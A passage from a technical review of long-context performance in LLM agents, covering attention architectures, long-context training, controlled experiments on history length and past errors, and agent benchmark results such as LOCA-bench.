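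Written reasoning removes the limit in principle. Schnabel and colleagues prove that with enough intermediate steps, a 2-bit summary and 3 attended tokens suffice for any problem a computer can decide. OpenAI's o3 did very well on the hard problems, sometimes using more than 10,000 reasoning tokens. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) extends the analysis to the number of reasoning tokens a problem requires. If an agent updates a list of unfinished files at every turn, it can look up the latest list instead of solving a hard problem. The explanation remains a hypothesis about trained models because Schnabel and colleagues don't know what causes the small effective bandwidth.

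### What each kind of attention keeps

In full attention, computation grows with the square of the input length, which is a heavy load for agents. The alternatives that need less computation differ in what a layer keeps of the earlier input.

| Type of attention | What a layer keeps | What it reads for each new token | How it can lose a distant fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | An entry for every token | All entries | Other tokens dilute its weight |
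| Sliding-window | Entries for the most recent tokens | Those entries | The fact leaves the window |
| Linear | A state of fixed size, updated at every token | The state | Later updates blur or overwrite it |
| Learned sparse | An entry for every token | A small selection made by an indexer | The indexer doesn't select it |

Attention windows can be very short. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash uses a 128-token window, which is less than half the length of one model output in the worked example. Developers therefore usually build hybrids, in which some layers keep full attention and the rest use a window or linear attention. The model can then use distant facts through the full-attention layers.

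How much a sliding attention window reduces performance depends on whether the task needs distant text. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) added windows to existing models without retraining them. The models kept 99% of their original performance on short reasoning tasks. On two long-context tests with 4,000-token inputs, they kept only 20% and 25% with a 256-token window, compared with 2.2% and 5% for a method that converts models to linear attention. In *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026), an 8,192-token window matched full attention on competition mathematics (35.8% against 34.2%), although the solutions averaged about 19,000 tokens. With a 2,048-token window, the score fell to 27.7% and the solutions grew to about 48,000 tokens. A mathematical derivation can often continue from its latest lines, but a coding agent may need an error message from fifty turns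 earlier.

### MiniMax's comparison

The Chinese company MiniMax published one of the most detailed comparisons at large scale. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, combined linear and full attention and appeared to match full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at reasoning that links several facts. For M2, a model with 230 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active for each token, the company tried sliding-window hybrids. It converted full-attention models by continuing their pre-training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, and it varied the ratio of layers, the position settings and the placement of the windows.

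None of the alternatives was good enough, and M2 kept full attention in every layer. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports these scores. The agent tests (SWE-bench Verified and those listed below it) were run after fine-tuning, and the rest were run before it.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER, most common words, 32K | 99.0 | 99.0 |
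| RULER, most common words, 128K | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several lookups, 32K | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several lookups, 128K | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translation into English from a rare language (MTOB) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Translation from English into that language (MTOB) | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 26.7 | 23.8 |
| BrowseComp-zh (web search) | 32.8 | 28.7 |
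| GAIA (general assistant) | 53.4 | 51.5 |
| XBench-ds (web search) | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-bench telecom (customer service) | 32.5 | 21.0 |

RULER is a set of artificial tests at controlled lengths. The hybrid matched full attention on both RULER tests at 32,000 tokens but fell behind at 128,000, by 18 points on finding the most common words and by 6 points on looking up several items. Counting words draws on the whole text, much like the majority problem, so lookup tests alone would have missed most of the loss. In the translation tests, where the model learns the language from reference material in its prompt, the hybrid lost 15 to 18 points.

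The agent results are less clear. Full attention scored higher on five of the seven tests, but most of the gaps are small given the number of tasks. τ²-bench has 114 tasks each in telecom and retail, so the hybrid's loss in telecom amounts to 13 tasks and its gain in retail to 6. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the telecom gap is about two standard errors, and the retail gap is less than one. The 4.5-point gap on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, is about one and a half standard errors.

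*The MiniMax-M2 Series* attributes the pattern to length, reporting that the hybrids did significantly worse on agent tasks and other evaluations beyond 32,000 tokens. But the published scores aren't broken down by the length of the history, so they can't show that the failures were in the long episodes. The evidence for a loss of distant text is strong in the RULER and translation tests but only suggestive for agents.

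### Why Xiaomi reached the opposite conclusion

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) defends a more extreme hybrid, with five sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer. Xiaomi compared designs on a 32-billion-parameter model, which it trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens before extending its context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The hybrid with a 128-token window and full attention both scored 89.4 on RULER at 32,000 tokens. The hybrid scored higher on NoLiMa, a retrieval test (51.2 against 49.7), and on GSM-Infinite, a test with mathematics problems hidden in long text (17.3 against 12.3).

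The two companies agree up to this length, since MiniMax also found a tie on RULER at 32,000 tokens. They differ on longer contexts, where Xiaomi published no comparison with an otherwise identical full-attention model. Its finished base model found 98.6% of hidden items at 128,000 tokens and 96.7% at 256,000, but MiniMax's hybrid also did fairly well on lookups, so GSM-Infinite provides stronger evidence. On that test, MiMo-V2-Flash fell from 37.7 at 16,000 tokens to 29.0 at 128,000, where two larger base models with full attention scored 28.7 and 8.8. Those two models differ by 20 points despite having the same general kind of attention, so training and data must account for much of the variation.

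Attention sinks are another possible explanation. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head must assign weight even when no token is useful, and models learn to put that weight on the first few tokens. A sliding window soon cuts those tokens off. A learnable sink adds a term to the softmax denominator to absorb the unneeded weight. In Xiaomi's experiment, the hybrid scored 54.9 on MMLU without sinks and 58.3 with them, against 57.3 for full attention. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a more recent hybrid with three window layers per full layer, which also has a sink in every layer.

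MiniMax also tried sinks, and its pre-training lead, Sun, says in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that they weren't the problem. Xiaomi's results don't contradict this, because Xiaomi reported the version without sinks only on general benchmarks. In Xiaomi's model, sinks repaired a loss that was already visible on short inputs. MiniMax's hybrid had no such loss on MMLU but failed at 128,000 tokens.

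Sun instead blames the conversion. The heads that retrieve distant text form early in pre-training, and continued training can hardly move them. If a conversion limits a layer with such heads to an attention window, the model loses them. Xiaomi's model had windows from the beginning, so its retrieval heads could form in the layers with full attention.

Experiments by Zhipu AI support the first part of this account. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model in which half of the 40 layers were limited to a 4,096-token attention window. Without any retraining, a fixed alternating pattern lowered the RULER score at 128,000 tokens from 75.3 to 6.5, while a pattern found by searching for the best layers lowered it only to 54.0. After 190 billion tokens of further training, the alternating pattern scored 44.9 and the searched one 69.6. This training used contexts of 64,000 tokens, so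 the scores at 128,000 partly measure how well the models extrapolate. But even at 64,000 tokens, the alternating version was 19 points behind full attention, while the searched version was less than 2 points behind.

Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation*, using LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations. Accuracy was 64.6% with full attention in a well-chosen quarter of the layers, compared with 65.0% with full attention in half the layers, spaced at regular intervals. So in a converted model, which layers keep full attention can matter as much as how many do. Neither experiment involved training a hybrid from scratch, so the main evidence for the second part of Sun's account, that early windows avoid the problem, is Xiaomi's results up to 32,000 tokens.

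Liu and colleagues trained hybrids from scratch, though only with 376 million to 3 billion parameters. After training on 4,000-token texts, hybrids with 128-token windows handled longer inputs better than hybrids with linear attention. After further training on 32,000-token texts, the linear-attention hybrids did better. In this second stage, the window layers changed much more than the full-attention layers, although they couldn't reach the distant text, and the models mostly improved at predicting from short contexts. Widening the windows to 2,048 tokens for this stage reduced the problem.

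This seems to conflict with Xiaomi's finding that a 512-token window scored much lower on NoLiMa than a 128-token one (38.5 against 51.2). But Xiaomi used each window size from the start, whereas Liu and colleagues widened theirs only for the later stage. They also found that short windows are better early on, perhaps because they force the full-attention layers to learn long-range retrieval. Both results would fit a schedule that starts with short windows and widens them later.

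Conversion and the choice of layers are therefore the best-supported explanations for MiniMax's result. A direct test would train hybrid and full-attention models from scratch on the same data, then compare them at 128,000 tokens or more on tasks harder than lookup. Xiaomi cautions that its findings may depend on the scale, data and training procedure it used.

### Learned sparse attention

MiniMax later adopted a design that keeps every token available. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the history into blocks of 128 tokens. For each new token, a small indexer scores the earlier tokens, gives each block the score of its highest-scoring token and selects the top 16 blocks, always including the current one. Ordinary attention then runs over only those 2,048 tokens, which would be 1.4% of the history in the worked example. Different groups of heads can select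 different blocks. Because choosing the top 16 has no useful gradient, the indexer is trained on a separate objective, which is to match the main attention's weight distribution.

The selection also limits dilution, since a relevant token competes with about 2,000 others however long the history becomes. The risk is instead that the indexer leaves out a relevant block, because that group of heads then gives the block no weight in that layer.

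Lai and colleagues tested the method by converting a full-attention version of a 109-billion-parameter model, using 400 billion tokens of continued training and then 140 billion tokens of long texts. At 128,000 tokens, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER against 72.0 for full attention, and 45.9 against 46.5 on HELMET, another collection of long-context tests. So conversion doesn't always ruin long-range retrieval. It may do less harm here because the attention heads that use distant text can still attend to it. A smaller pilot model predicted agent transcripts better with learned selection than when the same amount of attention went to the first block and a fixed window of recent text.

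These results are weaker evidence about agents than the earlier M2 comparison, because Lai and colleagues didn't run any agents. They measured perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token of a transcript, and found almost no difference (1.218 against 1.216 on software tasks). Most tokens in a transcript are easy to predict from the text just before them, so an average over all tokens can hide a failure at the few points where a distant fact matters. On RULER's word-counting tests, the full-attention baseline scored only 46, compared with 90 for M2's baseline on a similar test, which left less room for a loss to appear. Lai and colleagues list a remaining gap in long-context retrieval as future work.

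DeepSeek's sparse attention, which selects individual tokens instead of blocks, also came close to full attention in Zhipu AI's tests. After the company converted GLM-5's base model with 20 billion tokens of sparse training, the model scored 86.0 on one question-answering test at 128,000 tokens, against 79.7 with full attention, and 63.0 against 66.3 on another. A smaller model lost about 8 points on RULER at that length when only the indexer had been trained, but 0.35 points after joint training on 150 billion tokens. *GLM-5* calls the method "lossless by construction", which is too strong because the result depends on how well the trained indexer selects tokens. The indexer also made reinforcement learning unstable until the developers made its selection deterministic.

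### Training on long texts

How well a model uses the tokens its architecture lets it reach depends on its training. Developers usually train on short texts first and lengthen them in stages. M2's training length rose from 8,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 192,000. GLM-5 trained on 1 trillion tokens in sequences of 32,000 tokens, then 500 billion at 128,000 and 50 billion at 200,000, with a growing share of long documents and synthetic agent episodes. The data also included code files combined with the issues and changes that referred to them, and sequences that interleaved similar texts to place related passages far apart.

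The final training stage, at 200,000 tokens, also improved GLM-5's performance on inputs within 128,000 tokens. This may be because a model learns the upper part of its range poorly if training stops there, since few examples contain links between passages nearly that far apart. But the stage also added 50 billion training tokens and a new kind of data that exercised recall over long conversations. *GLM-5* reports no scores that would separate these effects.

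Studies from 2026 suggest that long-context training carries over to agent tasks. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) applied 50 steps of reinforcement learning on long-context reasoning problems to a 4-billion-parameter model already trained as an agent. The model's score rose by 7.0 points on BrowseComp, a web-search test, and by 4.8 points on GAIA, where a task counted as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. This is a fairly direct test because the added training wasn't agent training, but it may have improved general reasoning as well as the use of distant text. The researchers call the result preliminary.

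*TrajLong* (2026) turns records of agent episodes into long-context questions that require finding and combining facts from different turns or working out how a state changed. Two models, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, were trained on these questions before ordinary fine-tuning. They did better than models that were only fine-tuned, both on long-context tests and on search, tool-use and coding tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of long-range reading, because the better models also received more training, and the extra training used material from agents' work.

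Training on agent data also improves long-context ability. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) trained a model with an 8,000-token context on 100 billion tokens of a mix that included agent episodes, at lengths up to 256,000 tokens. On RULER, the resulting model scored within about five points of a model with dedicated long-context training at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, but 14 points lower at 256,000. With the dedicated stage added, it scored higher than that model at every length from 64,000 to 256,000. When the model also learned to predict the tool results in the agent episodes, its score on SWE-bench Verified dropped by about 10 points. Agents apparently benefit more from long histories as context for their own actions than from learning to reproduce the logs and files in them.

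## Controlled experiments on length, distance and past errors

Records of finished episodes don't reliably show how a long history affects an agent, because harder tasks produce longer episodes. Earlier studies had found that failed coding episodes were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 agents on the same tasks and found the opposite. On the 416 tasks that only some agents solved, the successful agents took 44.0 steps on average and the unsuccessful ones 39.6. Controlled experiments avoid confusing the effects of length and task difficulty by keeping the task fixed and changing one property of the input. In an early and widely cited example, the 2023 "lost in the middle" finding, models used a fact best when it was near the beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle.

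### Length when the model can find everything

A model can fail on a long input because it doesn't find the relevant passage or because it reasons badly after finding it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate these causes. They used short problems in mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval), plus a simple task of their own, summing three of 50 listed numbers. They split each problem into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure.

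Llama 3.1 8B recited 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, both without the essays and with 30,000 tokens of them, but its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Mistral 7B went from solving 34.8% of the programming problems to solving none, although its recitation improved. Recitation and accuracy diverged less clearly on the summing task, where Llama's accuracy fell from 96% to 11% and its recitation from 100% to 83%.

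The recitation runs show that a model can copy the evidence when the prompt asks for it, but not that it found the evidence in the runs where it only had to solve the problem. The experiments that removed text that could distract the model are therefore more informative. Du and colleagues replaced the essays with whitespace, then moved the whitespace in front of the evidence so that the evidence and question were adjacent. Finally, they put the padding back in the middle but masked it so the model couldn't attend to it. The table gives Llama's change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of padding.

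| Padding | Summing | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | −85.0 | −12.3 | −24.2 | −47.6 |
| Whitespace between evidence and question | −48.0 | −7.0 | −20.2 | −31.7 |
| Whitespace before the evidence | −20.0 | −7.1 | −19.4 | −18.3 |
| Masked padding between evidence and question | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |

The last two rows separate dilution from distance, two mechanisms described in the previous section. Masking removes dilution but leaves the evidence 30,000 positions from the question. Putting whitespace before the evidence removes the distance but leaves the competing tokens. Accuracy fell in both cases, and on three of the four tasks it fell much further with distance alone. Du and colleagues connect the drop to a bias towards positions common in training. If they are right, a model with more long-context training should lose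 less accuracy.

The larger models that Du and colleagues tested mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and at most 3.1 on the other tasks. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.9 points on any task and gained 6.2 on GSM8K. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but its published scores for summing and programming are identical at every length, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake. Each experiment was run only once, and the other large drops come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that are now well out of date. The experiments show that length alone can reduce accuracy, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much a current agent loses.

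They also tested a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence, then answers from a new, short prompt that contains only the recitation and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a question-answering test from RULER. An agent that restates the important facts just before it acts gets only part of this benefit, because the rest of the history stays in the input. This is closer to the third row of the table, where the evidence was next to the question and Llama still lost 7 to 20 points.

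### Distance and interruptions in a long run

An agent needs facts from many distances back in its context at once. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per turn, with its written reasoning turned off. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, copy a code and add two integers. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead. The duplicates came 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps after the original.

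The model's error rate in recognising duplicates rose from about 2 per 1,000 steps in the first half of the run to 11 per 1,000 in the second. Misses did not increase at the two short distances, where the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. The increase came from misses at long distances and from false alarms on new codes, which rose from 1 to 39. Distance alone doesn't explain the errors, because the model missed 20 of 80 duplicates at 150 steps but only 8 of 80 at 300. The false alarms suggest that the growing number of similar codes also led the model to mix them up.

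By contrast, the model never got the counter wrong in 20 runs of 400 steps. Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record and removed it afterwards, so the input never contained more than one block. The counter now failed in all 20 runs, while errors in copying and adding hardly changed. At step 100, the block had lengthened the input only from roughly 5,900 to 6,700 tokens. A shorter block that listed the codes seen so far, and was meant to help, also made the counter fail in every run. In this task, a value that the model had to carry from turn to turn was much easier to disrupt than work on the current record, and total input length was a poor predictor of the disruption.

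### Past errors in the running-sum task

Histories for the same task can also differ in the mistakes the model has already made. Sinha and colleagues' formula for task length assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, and they also tested this assumption. They gave models a dictionary that paired 100 five-letter words with integers between −99 and 99. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and write the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

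All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of them almost perfectly over long runs when that was their only task. The errors came from doing both while keeping a running total.

Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the run continued. Either the growing input or the growing number of mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an injected error didn't automatically make the next answer count as wrong. With an error-free history, any decline since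 the first turn comes from length. Any further decline as the share of errors rises is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its history contains its own earlier errors.

Both effects appeared in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. At turn 100, accuracy was below its starting level even with an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models did better with the error-free history. Three very large models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when they answered without written reasoning and the history had no errors. Their accuracy still fell as Sinha and colleagues injected more errors, so scale nearly removed the effect of length in this task but did not remove self-conditioning.

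That result covers many turns but not long inputs. A hundred turns of one word and one number each come to only a few thousand tokens, compared with 150,000 in the worked example of a coding agent. The very large models may therefore still perform worse on histories as long as those that agents produce.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from pre-training, in which a model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text. A text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains good examples, because the model continues in their style.

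An early mistake can also do harm without making new mistakes more likely. Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value and never corrected it. Under Sinha and colleagues' measure, those later turns would be correct, since each one adds the right amount. But if an agent is scored only once, at the end, an inherited error can lower its score as much as a new one. When Serval placed a reminder of the true count before every later record, all 20 runs returned to the right value within two steps.

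### Why the reasoning models did not self-condition

The Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models pursue the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may work out each turn afresh because the chat format deletes the reasoning of earlier turns. In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

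The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the Qwen3 reasoning models had both the training and the deletion of earlier reasoning. Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still self-conditioned, but they had neither. Their earlier reasoning had to stay in the history because they stopped reasoning without it. Limiting Gemma 3 12B to its most recent turns reduced the effect, so less exposure to old mistakes helps. When prompted to check their earlier totals, the Gemma models improved in early turns but ran out of context sooner, while the Qwen3 models often made errors in the checking itself.

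The cause matters for agents that keep old reasoning in their history, as Anthropic's newer models do by default. These agents should still have the protection if it comes from reinforcement learning, but may have lost it if it comes from deleting old reasoning. Running a reasoning model on the same task with and without its earlier reasoning would test this directly.

The running-sum task also makes it easy for a model to ignore its old answers. Every word the model has received is still in the input, so a reasoning model can recompute the total from the beginning. A coding agent often can't start over like this, because its earlier actions have changed the files it is working on.

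There appears to be no published rerun of the running-sum task on the frontier models of 2026. The nearest evidence concerns earlier actions that were correct at the time. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, on calendar, task-list and email tools. After an agent completed one task, the researchers changed a detail of the tool, such as a field name, without announcing it. When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents with no earlier task succeeded 63% of the time. The success rate was 100% for agents whose earlier task used the current version and 23% for those whose earlier task used the old version.

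Even when the tool definition in their input listed the new field name, agents repeated the old call and succeeded in only 49% of cases. Written reasoning didn't prevent this. One model wrote that it could search the documentation again but "already know[s] the format from the previous search". So the Qwen3 result doesn't generalise to all reliance on earlier turns. The reasoning models in the running-sum task didn't refer to their old answers, whereas Xu and colleagues' agents treated an old call as a reason to skip checking.

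### Imitation of earlier replies

Copying would explain why both wrong and outdated actions persist. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of copying in the attention weights. They found a diagonal pattern, in which a model generating a token attends unusually strongly to tokens near the same position in its earlier replies. They call the associated tendency to imitate those replies conversational inertia. As the history grew, the share of attention on the model's own replies rose steadily, while the share on the environment's messages stayed about the same.

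To connect this pattern with behaviour, Wan and colleagues trained models to resist it. At each sampled state, the model generated one action from the full history and another from only the most recent rounds. When the two differed, they trained the model to prefer the action from the shorter history, using direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. This training needed no rewards from the environment and changed only 0.4% of the model's parameters.

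The experiments also included periodic clearing, in which the software lets the history grow to 12 rounds, then deletes all but the latest one. The table gives average scores across eight environments, including ALFWorld, a shopping site and several games. Qwen3-8B ran without written reasoning.

| Model | Full history | Last 6 rounds | Summaries | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
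| Qwen3-8B, after preference training | 59.0 | 67.4 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after preference training | 47.9 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 71.1 |

The full history gave the lowest average for every model, and periodic clearing gave the highest. Summaries added little beyond clearing, so much of their benefit may come from what they remove. But clearing deletes tool results as well as the model's replies, and it also shortens the input, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of imitation. Clearing also hurts performance when early information matters. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on ALFWorld with its full history and 54.5 with clearing.

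Preference training is a cleaner test because it changes the model and leaves the history unchanged. It reduced diagonal attention in Qwen3-8B by 11% and raised its average score with the full history by 4.6 points. In Llama, it changed the average scores by less than one point in either direction. The attention measure is coarse because it averages all the heads in the final layer. A high weight on a token also doesn't prove that the token caused the output. The evidence that imitation is a cause is therefore moderate for one small model and weak for the other.

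*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured copying more directly, though in even smaller models (six, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). It compared the probability that a model repeats a failed tool call before and after the call and its error message enter the history. Adding them made repetition more likely. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, 83% of the increase remained, so the text of the call caused most of it.

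Deleting the failed attempt multiplied exact repetitions by 2.6, because a model that always picks its most probable output produces the same output again when given the same input. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. During reinforcement learning, the software samples outputs at random, so a model retrying from an identical history can choose a different output.

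### Failed attempts in working environments

Synthetic tasks lack the environment in which a real agent acts. In the running-sum task, a wrong answer changes only the text, the researchers decide where the errors occur, and no feedback from an environment reveals them. A real agent makes more errors on hard tasks, its errors can alter files or databases, and the resulting error messages can help it recover. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. But no one can tell from a transcript whether the agent would have succeeded with a different history.

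Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should test claims that an agent failed because of its history by stopping the agent partway, restoring the exact state of its environment, changing only the history and letting the agent continue. Restoring the exact state is difficult. In an environment where tools failed at random 20% of the time, copies restored from the same snapshot all matched one another but diverged from the original run in 20 of 24 cases, because the snapshot had omitted the position of the random number generator.

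Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran an experiment of this kind with Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld. A quarter or half of the way through an episode, they inserted one to three failed turns, each with an invalid action and its error message. The failed turns didn't change the environment or use up any of the agent's remaining actions. For comparison, they inserted neutral turns with the same number of tokens. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points.

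| Turns inserted | Failed, at one quarter | Neutral, at one quarter | Failed, at half | Neutral, at half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Three neutral turns caused about two-thirds of the loss that three failed turns did. The content of the failures accounts for the rest, between 1.9 and 3.8 points across all the comparisons. Both effects are far smaller than the raw gap in ordinary runs, where Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failures and 6.7% when failures made up at least 40% of the text. Most of that gap probably reflects harder tasks and agents that were already stuck.

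Removing an error from the history can also hurt performance if its effects remain in the environment. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had saved a wrong value while filling in a plan, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The models got 66% of the next open items right after a note that identified the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% after a neutral note. Rewriting the agent's action so that it appeared to have saved the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%. Both the note and the rewritten action included the correct value, but the rewritten history hid that the plan still needed fixing.

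A second experiment, on AppWorld, changed the message that followed a database write. When the write had not taken effect, task success was 28% after a false success message and 45% after a true failure message. When the write had taken effect, task success was 49% after a true success message and 38% after a false failure message. An error-free history in a synthetic task is always accurate because there is no outside world to contradict it, but editing an agent's history to look error-free can make it false.

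### What failed attempts do to the training signal

During reinforcement learning, the model generates its own histories, so a failed call at turn 3 becomes part of the context for every later action in that rollout. It can affect which actions the model samples and the score they earn. Suppose two rollouts of the same task are equally well planned, but one contains a few malformed commands. If those commands make later mistakes more likely, that rollout may fail. GRPO then applies the same penalty to every action in it, including mistakes the model might not have made after a cleaner history.

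Rollouts with more failed attempts also tend to have longer histories, so comparing successful and failed rollouts mixes the effect of length with the effect of errors. The two effects call for different remedies. If length causes most of the harm, developers can shorten the history or train on longer ones. If errors cause most of it, the model has to learn to avoid them or recover from them, and shortening the history helps only when it removes the harmful text and keeps the information about what went wrong. Wang and colleagues' results with neutral turns suggest that, for a small model on ALFWorld, length is at least as important as content once several turns have accumulated. Nobody has shown that the same is true for larger models or for histories of 100,000 tokens.

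Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce these errors through training. They computed a second advantage from the share of an episode's tool calls that ran without an error, and combined it with the usual advantage for success. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B trained this way succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 31.2% after training on outcomes alone. Text from failed calls fell from 8.7% of the history to 2.8%. Across six combinations of model and environment, larger reductions in failure text were associated with larger gains in accuracy.

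These results fit the idea that cleaner histories make later decisions better, but they could have other explanations. The baseline was weak. Training on outcomes alone left Qwen3-8B at its starting score of about 31%, whereas in Tang and colleagues' experiments GRPO brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to about 73% on ALFWorld. The added advantage can also provide a gradient when every rollout in a group has the same outcome. One way to separate these explanations would be to evaluate both trained models with the failed calls removed from their histories, at least where those calls had changed nothing in the environment. If the gap between the models stayed the same, cleaner histories would not explain it.

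## Agent benchmarks and the differences between models

Most of the controlled experiments used small models, simple tasks or short histories. Agent benchmarks are closer to real work. They test larger models that operate inboxes, spreadsheets and search engines over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Their results are harder to interpret, because a longer history usually comes with a larger or harder task.

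### LOCA-bench

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tried to vary the amount of text without changing the task. They adapted 15 tasks from an existing agent benchmark and built local copies of the services involved, including email, a calendar, an online shop and the course website Canvas. In one task, the agent collects the dates of all final exams from course announcements and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. The researchers can generate more courses and emails while keeping the instructions the same.

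Zeng and colleagues measured an environment's size by running scripted tool calls that fetched everything an agent would need to read, then counting the tokens. Sizes range from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each task has five random versions, which gives 75 runs per model at each size. A run succeeds only if the environment's final state is exactly right. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the seven sizes.

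| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Medium | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 130K | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200K | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
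| GLM-4.7 | 200K | 76.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Results at 8,000 tokens poorly predict results at 128,000. Claude led GPT-5.2 by 24 points in the smallest environments but trailed it slightly in the two largest sizes. Kimi K2 solved two more of the 75 smallest environments than GPT-5.2 did, but at 128,000 tokens its success rate was about a fifth of GPT-5.2's.

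Limited context windows explain some of the decline. When a history outgrew a model's window, the software cut off the oldest part, and the agent had to fetch the lost results again. Claude's runs in the 128,000-token environments averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window. At 256,000 tokens, four of the seven models' windows were too small for the whole environment, and Kimi K2's could barely hold it. But Gemini had by far the largest window and still lost 47 points. All seven models also lost between 20 and 49 points as the environments grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, although every window could hold twice that much.

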